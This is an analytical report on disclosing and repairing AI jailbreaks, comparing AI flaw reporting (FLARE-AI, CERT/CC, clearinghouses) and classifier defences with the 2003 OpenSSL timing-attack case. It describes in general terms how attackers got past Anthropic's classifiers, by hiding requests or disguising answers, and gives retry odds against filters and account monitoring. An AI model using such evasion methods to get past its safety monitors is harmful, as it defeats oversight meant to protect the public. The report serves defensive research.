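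The project grew out of a 2024 workshop on the testing of AI systems by people outside the companies that make them. The resulting plan, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and others, 2025), by researchers and lawyers from 24 organisations, proposed a standard report for AI flaws, company programmes that would accept all kinds of flaws and protect the people reporting them, and a central body to pass reports on. FLARE-AI provides the standard report and is a start on the central body. It can't provide the company programmes, because only the companies can promise not to take legal action against people who report flaws.

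Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and 0DIN. Three accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed publication, and eight coordinated with other organisations in some way. But the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes that allow publication are for security vulnerabilities, not the invitation-only jailbreak bounties. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence, though, that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

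The forms asked for very different things. One from MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form had seven. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product to repair a flaw. Of these details, most forms asked only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who handle reports called this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

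Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and two for CERT/CC. People who find flaws wanted a short form, while the organisations receiving reports wanted more detail. Security researchers also tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes such as adding "unknown" as an answer.

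The finished form has eight steps and starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Merely possessing such material can be a crime, so answering yes to the third question replaces the rest of the form with advice on which authorities to contact. The researcher with the shared jailbreak would answer no, yes and no, and the form would then add questions about malicious use.

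Next the researcher describes the flaw and selects the affected products. Six fields are required, and the longest version of the form has about 30. The website shows the company policies that the flaw may violate and suggests where to send the report. For example, if the researcher selects a Claude model and a GPT model, the suggestions include Anthropic, OpenAI, and suitable coordinators and databases.

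FLARE-AI then produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other organisations' software can read it. The researcher can just download the file, or choose recipients for the website to send it to. By default, the website doesn't store the report or ask who the researcher is.

### Who receives the reports

Many more organisations helped design FLARE-AI than are known to receive reports from it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, MITRE, Hugging Face (a company that hosts open-weight models) and the AI Incident Database all took part, and Longpre and colleagues write that several partners have committed to connecting their systems. At launch, Zhu and colleagues described the website as a demonstration that delivered reports to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them, but did not name those organisations. For other organisations, the website produced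 a list of suitable recipients and a file to send them.

CERT/CC is the clearest confirmed place to report a jailbreak. Carnegie Mellon University reported in July that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if they think it warrants the effort, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute, who advised the project, said CERT/CC could issue CVE numbers and vulnerability notes for the flaws. CERT/CC had not given CVE numbers to the three jailbreaks it published in 2025.

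The researcher could also have gone to CERT/CC directly, as the finders of those jailbreaks did. CERT/CC and 0DIN both accept reports about any company's system. CERT/CC also allows anonymity, although its own form has 13 compulsory fields. The claim in the subtitle of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay that researchers have "nowhere safe" to report dangerous flaws is therefore an exaggeration. A fairer complaint would be that few AI researchers know about these options. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were even less aware of coordinators such as CERT/CC than software security experts were.

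Nobody has yet published evidence that FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs, and its designers list measuring this as future work. The form also can't make a company answer. If FLARE-AI sent a report to SpaceXAI's safety address, the researcher might get the same automated reply as Barton-Cooper. Sending a copy to CERT/CC would help more, because it records when it notified each vendor and can publish a note if a vendor stays silent.

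### The Forum, the government and an independent clearinghouse

The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, warn each other. In principle this solves the researcher's problem at those companies, since one that receives a jailbreak could pass it on within hours to engineers at the others who know how to use the information. But the researcher can't tell whether that has happened, and companies outside the Forum may hear nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish figures on how much they share. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether members use the agreement often or not at all.

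A US executive order of 2 June 2026 called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a central government office that would collect reports and pass them to the people who need them. Carnegie Mellon University describes FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as well placed to send it reports. A government office could get companies' attention more easily than an individual can, and it could combine reports with intelligence about attackers.

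Its focus on cybersecurity would suit the hacking part of the researcher's jailbreak better than the biological part. Companies may also be wary of sharing their findings with it, because the government restricted Fable 5 only ten days after the order. Foreign vendors such as DeepSeek and Mistral AI might not want to depend on a US agency.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearinghouse that would check finders' identities, accept their reports year-round, and then grade the jailbreaks by a common standard with help from outside specialists. It would notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would then help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund the companies contribute to, and release statistics on how long each company took to repair its models.

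CERT/CC already does much of this, but it doesn't pay finders, and judging whether an answer about biology is dangerous requires different expertise from judging a software flaw. Adding payments and that expertise to CERT/CC might be quicker than building a new organisation. Either way, a clearinghouse funded by the companies could be pressured to grade jailbreaks leniently, although publishing its statistics would make that easier to notice. Officials told at the same time as vendors would also hear of a jailbreak before anyone had measured it, which is roughly what went wrong in June 2026. A short delay for vendors to check the report could avoid that, but governments may not accept one for the most dangerous jailbreaks.

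### Many unrepaired jailbreaks in one place

Any clearinghouse would be a target for attackers because it would collect information about flaws in one place, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. CERT/CC learned this from hack4life's leaks in 2003.

A stolen collection of jailbreaks could be worse in some ways than a stolen collection of software flaws. The timing attack took skill and a nearby computer, but a jailbreak may be a paragraph of text that works as soon as someone pastes it into a chatbot. But companies could quickly block leaked prompts on the models they host, though not on open-weight models.

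FLARE-AI avoids a central store by keeping no copies. However, each recipient then has one. If every recipient independently has a probability $p$ of leaking a report, the chance that at least one of $n$ recipients leaks it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With an assumed $p$ of 2%, sending a report to the researcher's five companies gives about a 10% chance of a leak. Sending it to a dozen organisations raises that to about 22%, and sending it to 50, roughly the number of vendors that received the leaked drafts in 2003, raises it to about 64%. The 2% is only an illustration, and real recipients vary a great deal, but the risk grows with each recipient, so making it easy to add more can be dangerous. A routing system depends on the security of every inbox it sends to, rather than on the security of one large collection, as a clearinghouse does.

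A coordinator could combine features of the two designs. It could send the full prompt only to companies whose models it has found to be vulnerable, and give databases and other organisations a general description. It could also delete prompts once every affected vendor has confirmed a repair, though if the Inception report is right, someone would need to keep a copy to check that the repair still works.

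Routing can also be abused. Someone could flood companies with false reports, perhaps written by an AI model, so that the real ones are hard to find. Allowing anonymous reports protects finders who fear legal trouble but makes flooding harder to stop. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan to verify every finder would create a list of people who know how to get dangerous answers from AI models, and the clearinghouse would have to protect that list too.

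## Repairing one jailbreak across many deployers

Once a report has reached every affected company, each one has to repair its own model. RSA blinding made repair unusually easy in 2003. It blocked the whole method of attack, anyone could check it by repeating the published experiment, it slowed a server by at most 10%, and OpenSSL could turn it on for everyone. No known repair for jailbreaks does as well on all four points. The best ones now take little compute and run by default, but they block only some of the jailbreaks in a class, and outsiders have trouble checking them.

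### Blocking a class from a few examples

The simplest repair is to block the reported wording, but an attacker can get around that by rewording the prompt. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a vendor could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only one example. They did not expect anyone to build an unbreakable defence soon. Attackers had broken one of the strongest new defences for language models within hours of its release.

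The method starts with one successful jailbreak. A language model writes about a thousand imitations for each class, asking for other forbidden things. The vendor then trains a filter on these imitations and on harmless requests, so that it learns to tell the two apart.

The researchers tried this on six classes of jailbreak and three models (GPT-4o and two small open-weight models from Meta and Mistral). They tested each filter on new jailbreaks of the same kind and on unfamiliar variants. The best filter reduced the success rate by 99.6% on familiar kinds and by 93.6% on the variants, so about one in 16 of the variants that used to work still did. It increased refusals of harmless requests only slightly. A simpler defence, in which an AI model wrote text-matching rules, also did well on familiar kinds, but its effectiveness fell much more on the variants.

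However, the researchers chose the variants in advance. A real attacker would see that a jailbreak had stopped working and change it until it worked again. The method also depends on the vendor noticing a successful jailbreak.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on more realistic data. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier system and sorted them by date. It trained a classifier on imitations of the first half, then tested it on the second. The success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. These attackers weren't responding to the new classifier either, because they wrote their prompts before it existed.

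The repair, a new classifier, took 30 to 40 minutes to train and one or two hours to evaluate, although putting it into service could take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless questions. On one set of advanced biology questions, the share wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

These experiments support Barton-Cooper and Gleave over Google on how quickly a vendor can repair a jailbreak, at least for close variants of the jailbreak. But Anthropic itself allows weeks or months for attacks that expose a basic weakness in its defences.

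### Classifiers that look for the subject

A filter trained on one jailbreak learns to recognise that technique. A vendor can instead train a classifier to recognise forbidden subjects, whatever technique the attacker uses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. The developers write a "constitution", a set of rules defining harmful and acceptable content, and use a language model to produce training examples from it. One classifier then checks users' prompts and another checks the model's answers as it writes them. In principle, this can stop a jailbreak that nobody has reported, because the answer would still contain harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon.

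Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers. In more than 3,000 hours, none found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. A public challenge followed, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average.

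*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general ways attackers then got around the system. Some hid the request from the classifier that read prompts. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. The disguises made the model less useful to the attacker, but by very different amounts. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another.

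Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This repairs a whole class of jailbreaks, since it removes the blind spot that many different disguises relied on. But the new classifier needed about 50% more computing power, so they added a second classifier that uses less computing power to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to the first.

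In the final version, the first screen is a linear probe, which uses numbers that the guarded model has already computed while reading and writing. At each point in the text, it estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b),$$

where $a$ is the list of the model's internal values at that point, $w$ and $b$ are weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring words so that one odd word doesn't set it off. When the score is high, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two verdicts. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so fooling one does not necessarily fool the other.

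Paid attackers tested each version on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it made the model answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
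| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap screen, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell, but the gain in protection is less certain because so few high-risk jailbreaks were found. If the last system had been no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Chance could easily explain the last system's lead over the third. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

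Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the third system either, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The results of a bounty may therefore be weak evidence of what a well-equipped attacker could do.

A ban on hacking is harder to define than a ban on chemical weapons. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help users find software flaws that other widely available models can also find, and to block searches for flaws those models would miss. That boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, so even a perfect classifier would need retraining.

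### Training the model itself

A vendor can also train the model to refuse requests like the one reported. This requires no separate filter, and copies of the model keep the repair.

The evidence for relying on retraining is discouraging. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that widely known universal jailbreaks could get past the refusals of most AI models without classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues mention training models to resist disguises only as future work, and they treat the classifiers as the main factor in the whole system's robustness. Retraining a model can also change how it behaves on unrelated tasks, which matters to companies that have built products on it. That may be why Anthropic responded to Amazon's report on Fable 5 by adding a new classifier instead of changing the model.

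### Costs and defaults

The original 2025 classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of requests in real traffic and added 23% to the cost of running the model. The 2026 system refused 0.05% of requests during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic.

Refusals affect some users more than others, which such averages don't show. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic narrowed the block two months later. Staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to allow specific harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Students and doctors benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went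 to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

A broad block of this kind can give the vendor time after a serious report, because the vendor can switch it on before knowing exactly what to forbid. OpenSSL's developers did not have to decide whether to use such a stopgap when they adopted blinding.

| Repair | Covers the class? | Can outsiders check it? | Main cost | Can it be a default? |
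|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA blinding | Yes, for timing of the private-key calculation | Yes, by repeating the attack | A few percent more computing | Yes |
| Filter trained on a few examples | Mostly, for close variants | Only by sampling | More false refusals | Yes, on hosted models |
| Classifier trained on a subject | Partly, including some unreported jailbreaks | Only by sampling | False refusals, concentrated in some fields | Yes, with exemptions for vetted users |
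| Further model training | Unreliably | Only by sampling | Time, and possible changes elsewhere | Yes, in new versions |

Sampling takes many attempts. If a jailbreak still works 1% of the time, a finder who retries it 300 times has about a 5% chance of seeing only failures. Three hundred failures are therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%, but only for the wording tested. The vendor might also close the finder's account partway through, because it would see the same forbidden request sent hundreds of times.

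### Repeated attempts and account monitoring

Suppose a repaired classifier blocks 99% of attempts, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through. The probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

An attacker with an afternoon to spare would probably succeed. With blinding, by contrast, sending more queries does not help.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the 63% estimate could be too high or too low. If one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do, sending a single wording 100 times leaves the chance of success at 1%. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than 63%. Learning was easier for participants in Anthropic's public challenge because an automatic grader showed them how good their answers were. Even so, those who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the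 eighth. Someone trying to build a weapon would have no grader and might not recognise a wrong answer.

A single answer obtained through a jailbreak might be enough for a cyberattack, but Anthropic expects that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. At a 1% success rate, getting 30 answers would take 3,000 attempts on average.

If the vendor monitors accounts and closes each one after ten blocked attempts, the chance that an attacker succeeds before then falls to $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. But an attacker with ten accounts is back at 63%, unless the vendor can tell that the same person is behind them.

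The vendor has to keep past requests to find such patterns. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for storing prompts and answers for 30 days on Fable 5 and similar models. One of its examples is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic gives no figure for how often it catches such an attacker in time.

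### What Vassilev proved

Better engineering might not close all the remaining gaps. When NIST announced Apostol Vassilev's proof, it said that some prompt will always get past a finite set of guardrails. It compared the result to Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

The theorem in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, is narrower than that announcement. It concerns the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given prompt. Take a number $n$ and a prompt $x$ that some policy forbids, and consider the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$". The argument has four steps:

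1. Only finitely many programs have length $n$ or less, and each prints at most one prompt. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since one can always lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose a checker, which accepts only valid proofs, could verify the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and prints the prompt in question.
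3. That program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ binary digits to write down. For $n$ equal to a million, that is 20 digits. When $n$ is large enough, the program is shorter than $n$.
4. A program shorter than $n$ would then have printed a prompt that only programs longer than $n$ can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

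Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy, but the theorem alone doesn't establish this. A guardrail only has to decide whether to block a prompt, and it can do that without computing the length of the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev also defines the prompts in the proof as ones that the policy does block. For example, the theorem applies to a guardrail that refuses every request, even though no prompt can get past such a guardrail.

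Real models also accept prompts only up to a certain length. Vassilev extends the theorem to them, but the length limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones could exist in principle. In practice, nobody could compile it because there are far too many prompts to test.

His informal argument is more convincing. Human language is ambiguous, and a question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. A guardrail that allows such questions will sometimes help the thief, but blocking them all would fail the historian and the student. Anthropic's experience supports this argument, since attackers have at least partly bypassed each generation of its classifiers. NIST's conclusion is therefore probably right for any model that people would want to use, even though the theorem doesn't prove it.

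Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new jailbreaks, updating the guardrails whenever one is found, and planning to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is for finding a jailbreak to require more resources than attackers have. His proof does not rule out this aim, because it does not provide a method for finding jailbreaks.

Fifty hours of skilled work is a real obstacle, but only for the first attacker. Once somebody posts the result, everyone else can copy it. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak for its guarded models would be publicly available on at most 10% to 20% of days, or about 36 to 73 days a year. An attacker who doesn't care which model to use has better odds. If eight companies each had such a jailbreak in circulation on 10% of days, independently of one another, the attacker could jailbreak at least one company's model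 on about 57% of days.

### From one vendor to the next

For jailbreaks, the nearest equivalent to OpenSSL's single patch would be shared training data, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend. A company that had repaired a jailbreak could give other companies its examples of the jailbreak and its imitations of those examples, and each could train its own classifier on them. A third party could store the data securely.

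The 2024 experiment is somewhat encouraging because its three models, each from a different company, all had the same input filter. A widely used free filter could serve a role similar to OpenSSL's. But most large companies train their own classifiers and decide for themselves what to block, so one company's examples might include requests that another allows. The shared data would also carry the same risk of leaks as a clearinghouse.

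### Hosted models and cloud resale

A repair to a hosted model can reach the vendor's own users with their next request, so there is no direct counterpart here to the slow patching that left many servers exposed in 2002 and 2014.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude models through their cloud services. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back to its own products, it promised to restore it on the three clouds "as quickly as possible". The delay was harmless because the model had been switched off everywhere. If a vendor repaired a model that was still running, the same delay could leave cloud customers using the old classifier. Anthropic says its classifiers apply to traffic on all these services, but it does not say how quickly an update reaches each one.

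Monitoring has been harder than classifiers to extend to cloud platforms. Many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic stored none of their data. The rule introduced with Fable 5 overrode those contracts, with no way to opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, required customers to agree to data sharing before they could use the model.

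*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that Anthropic later offered. A customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, where automated systems search them for signs of misuse and send any alerts to the customer. This suits a bank when an employee misuses the model or someone steals a password. But an attacker who uses stolen accounts at several companies could be harder to spot, since each company would see only its own part of the attack. Until the new system is ready, some customers can use Fable 5 and its successors with no stored data, and so with less monitoring of this kind.

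### Older versions and applications with their own filters

Vendors often keep old models in service because customers have built products around them. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as generally available, all on the same cloud services. A separate classifier can guard several versions at once. A linear probe takes the least compute to run of the new defences, but it reads the internal values of one particular model, so the vendor has to train another for each version it keeps running.

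Claude models from before Fable 5 are also exempt from the 30-day storage rule. An attacker might prefer them for that reason, although they are less capable. No public record shows which repairs vendors apply to their older models, so it is hard to say whether these models stay vulnerable long after newer ones are repaired.

According to Forrester, companies that build applications on a model still need their own guardrails for anything they want to detect or prevent. For example, a shop might add a filter to stop its help desk from discussing anything but orders. If a jailbreak defeats that filter, the model's vendor can't repair the filter and may not know it exists. The shop has to find out about the jailbreak and update the filter itself, much as an administrator had to update a server in 2003.

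Some deployers use the model without the vendor's classifiers, so retraining a classifier doesn't repair the jailbreak for them. Anthropic, for example, exempts customers whose legitimate work the classifiers would block, after checking who they are and how they protect their systems. For those accounts, it relies on this vetting, on monitoring how the customers use the model, and on watching for leaked passwords and access keys.

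### Open-weight copies

A jailbreak almost certainly persists longest in open-weight models. The developer can publish a safer version or a better filter but can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone running a copy can leave the filter out.

In 2003, the owner of an unpatched server was a likely victim of the timing attack and so had a reason to install the patch. Someone running an unrepaired model may be the attacker, with a reason to leave it unrepaired. Anthropic counts the theft of its models' weights among the ways a weapon-maker could get a version without safeguards, but a weapon-maker would not need to steal the weights of an open-weight model.

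Many deployers of these models are honest, and a repair can still help them. The filter in the 2024 experiment was Llama Guard 2, which Meta had released for anyone to use. A company with a customer service chatbot could install an improved filter of this kind without changing the model. But somebody has to tell the company that the filter exists, and the company has to install it itself.

Nobody seems to have measured how many deployers make the repair. Researchers counted servers with Heartbleed by scanning the internet for machines that gave a telltale response. But they can't query a model on someone's private computer, and they may not be able to tell which model a chatbot on a public website runs or what filter it uses.

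## How long to wait and how much to publish

Some copies of a flawed program or model usually never get repaired, so disclosure policies set a publication date in advance instead of waiting for every fix. Many also stage the release of information, so that people learn about a flaw before they can read instructions for exploiting it.

### The deadlines and the reasons for them

CERT/CC's 45-day deadline for publishing flaws, which Hernan (2000) announced in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, took effect on 9 October 2000 and applies whether or not a repair exists. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that large organisations already find 45 days tough, so a shorter deadline would not realistically get repairs out sooner. It adds that if nobody publishes a flaw responsibly, finders often feel they have to publish it themselves to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC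 moves faster when attackers are already using a flaw, and more slowly when the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Government Technology reported in 2000 that CERT/CC would publish flaws but continue to withhold the code for exploiting them.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. In 2021 it added 30 days for users to install the patch before it publishes technical details, provided the vendor finishes the patch in time. Anderson's *Google Project Zero Adds 30-Day Grace Period to Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports that Tim Willis of Project Zero hoped separating the two periods would also reduce arguments over whether technical details help attackers more than defenders.

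In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced another change. About a week after reporting a flaw, Project Zero now publishes a notice giving the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical detail. Willis wanted to shorten the delay between a supplier's repair and its arrival in other companies' products. OpenSSL was such a supplier in 2003, and the makers of products built on it would have known from an early notice to expect an update. Willis conceded that the notices bring unwelcome attention to vendors that nobody else depends on. The 90-day deadline still applied in November 2026, when Google Project Zero listed flaws it had reported to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

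Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic will use shorter deadlines for flaws that its models find in other people's software and that it reports from 1 January 2027. Its previous 90-day deadline covers flaws reported earlier. If a flaw affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information they need before the public learns of it. It offers a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress, and goes to an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days. For flaws in its own products, Anthropic sets no deadline after which finders may publish.

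Maintainers may not be able to keep up with the reports. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about one in eight. Some of the reports were probably recent, and Anthropic promises to send them at a pace each project can handle, but a deadline doesn't give volunteers more time to write patches.

The Linux kernel's developers start counting later than others do, once a fix is finished. *Security bugs*, the kernel's instructions for people reporting flaws, allows a finder or an affected company to delay the fix's release by up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

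| Policy | When the public hears of the flaw | When full details can appear |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Generally 45 days after the first report | Attack code withheld, under the 2000 policy |
| Project Zero | About a week after the report, without technical details | Day 90 if unrepaired, or 30 days after a timely repair |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | After 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others, or at the patch if sooner; 7 days if attackers are using the flaw | Generally 30 days after the patch |
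| Linux kernel | Within 7 days of a finished fix, exceptionally 14 | The finder decides |

### Does disclosure speed up patches, and does it bring attacks?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to measure how disclosure affects vendors. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), they estimate that disclosure multiplies a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. Write $h(t)$ for the chance that a vendor that has not yet patched a flaw will do so on day $t$. Then

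$$h_{\text{public}}(t) \approx 2.4 \times h_{\text{secret}}(t).$$

If a vendor had a constant 1% chance of patching a secret flaw each day, the patch would take 100 days on average. At 2.4% a day, it would take about 42. The 1% is only an illustration, but an earlier version of the research, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), estimates that instant disclosure brings patches almost 29 days sooner.

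Open-source vendors patched faster than other vendors, and all vendors patched more slowly when a flaw had not gone through CERT/CC. The 2006 version suggests that CERT/CC's contacts and analysis may explain the difference CERT/CC made. The results also held in a second data set. However, flaws were not made public or kept secret at random, and some finders may have published because they knew a patch was close.

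The evidence on attacks is less favourable to publication. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that patched flaws attracted more attacks on average than unpatched ones, whether or not the unpatched ones were public. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced the attacks on it, although they gradually rose again later. When the patch was the first public sign of the flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually fell. The jump probably happened because attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what changed.

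How much the finder publishes also matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that finders disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed in a limited way. Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster, reached more of the possible targets and were more likely to begin soon after the report. Temple University's *MIS 9003* course notes, which appear to summarise the same study, add that the total volume of attacks did not change, because the attacks both started and ended earlier. These results favour telling people that a flaw exists while withholding instructions for exploiting it, at least for software that has a patch.

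### Four reasons to publish

The case for publishing a flaw usually rests on four premises: publication makes vendors act, it lets users protect themselves, it teaches other developers, and secrecy achieves little because attackers may find the flaw anyway. These premises don't hold equally well for the 2003 timing attack, a jailbreak of a hosted model and a jailbreak of an open-weight model.

The response to the timing attack is good evidence that publication makes vendors act. OpenSSL had a month of private notice but released its patch only after the paper came out, within days. The developers of libgcrypt, who had no defence ready to switch on, responded more slowly.

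The prospect of publication may be enough to get a vendor to fix a hosted model. When CERT/CC published the two shared jailbreaks in April 2025, it reported that several vendors had already changed their services. But if the later account of Inception working again on Claude is right, publicity did not keep it fixed. The developer of an open-weight model can respond to pressure by improving its next release, but that does not fix the copies people already have.

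Publication helped users most directly in 2003, because administrators could install the patch. People who chat with a hosted model have nothing to install, though a company that builds on it can add a filter or limit what an AI agent can change. Potential victims of attacks aided by a jailbroken model can do very little to protect themselves, even if they hear about the jailbreak.

The argument is stronger for companies running their own copies of an open-weight model. They may have no supplier that can fix the model or even knows they are using it, so a public notice could be the only way they hear about a jailbreak. The notice would also reach people who want a model without safeguards.

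Other developers, including those of OpenSSH and Crypto++, learned from the 2003 paper and added blinding. AI companies could instead share such lessons privately, as Anthropic proposed. That would reach the developers with the most users, but a university group or small company outside the arrangement would learn only from published work.

A jailbreak of an open-weight model may also work on other models, as Zou and colleagues' attack did on ChatGPT. A finder who wants to publish because nobody can repair the downloaded copies would first need to check whether the jailbreak also affects hosted models, which their providers can repair.

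The last premise, that attackers will find the flaw anyway, was weaker in 2003 than it might seem, because few people believed that a timing attack on a web server would work. Jailbreaks vary widely in how hard they are to find. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 was easy to find by accident, while the few people who beat Anthropic's 2025 challenge needed about 50 hours each.

A vendor that hosts a model can partly check this premise, which OpenSSL's developers could not do. If it has kept its users' recent prompts, it can search them for the jailbreak. Finding it would be a good reason to shorten the embargo, but finding nothing would be weaker evidence, because someone may be using different wording or saving the jailbreak for later. Nobody can make this check for open-weight models. Attackers can experiment with those on their own computers for as long as they like, so it is safer to assume that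 some of them will find the same jailbreak the finder did.

### What to publish about a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish some of the details and withhold the rest. An account of a jailbreak has at least five parts, and different people benefit from each.

| Part | Who can use it for defence | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| That the jailbreak exists | Customers and rival vendors, who know to ask about it | A reason to examine that model |
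| Its class | Rival vendors, deployers and researchers, who can test for it | Sometimes enough to rebuild it |
| The repair | Other vendors, who can copy it, and customers, who can ask whether they have it | Little if the filter stays on the vendor's servers, more if anyone can download it |
| The prompts | Vendors training filters, and anyone checking a repair | A working jailbreak wherever it is unrepaired |
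| The harmful output | Specialists judging how serious the jailbreak is | The dangerous information itself |

Announcing only that a jailbreak exists reveals very little. Willis argued in 2025 that the existence of flaws in software is no longer surprising or alarming, and this is at least as true of jailbreaks. A notice with the model's name and the dates of the report and repair would have filled several of the gaps in CERT/CC's jailbreak notes, at almost no risk.

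The class of a jailbreak is harder to disclose safely than the type of a software flaw. Readers who understood the principle of the timing attack still had to do most of the work of carrying it out, but for some jailbreaks, a clear one-sentence description gives readers most of what they need. The finder can be vague, but then rival vendors may not know what to test for. Another option is to publish the class together with a repair that covers it. Cunningham and colleagues did something similar in their paper on Anthropic's newer classifiers.

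Publishing a repair is probably safer for a hosted model than for ordinary software. A software patch shows attackers where the flaw was, which would explain the jump in attacks that Arora and colleagues found. A retrained classifier stays on the vendor's servers, and outsiders can learn about it only by sending prompts. The vendor can therefore announce the repair and the share of attempts it blocks without helping attackers much. This advantage disappears if the vendor releases the classifier, because attackers can then practise against their own copy.

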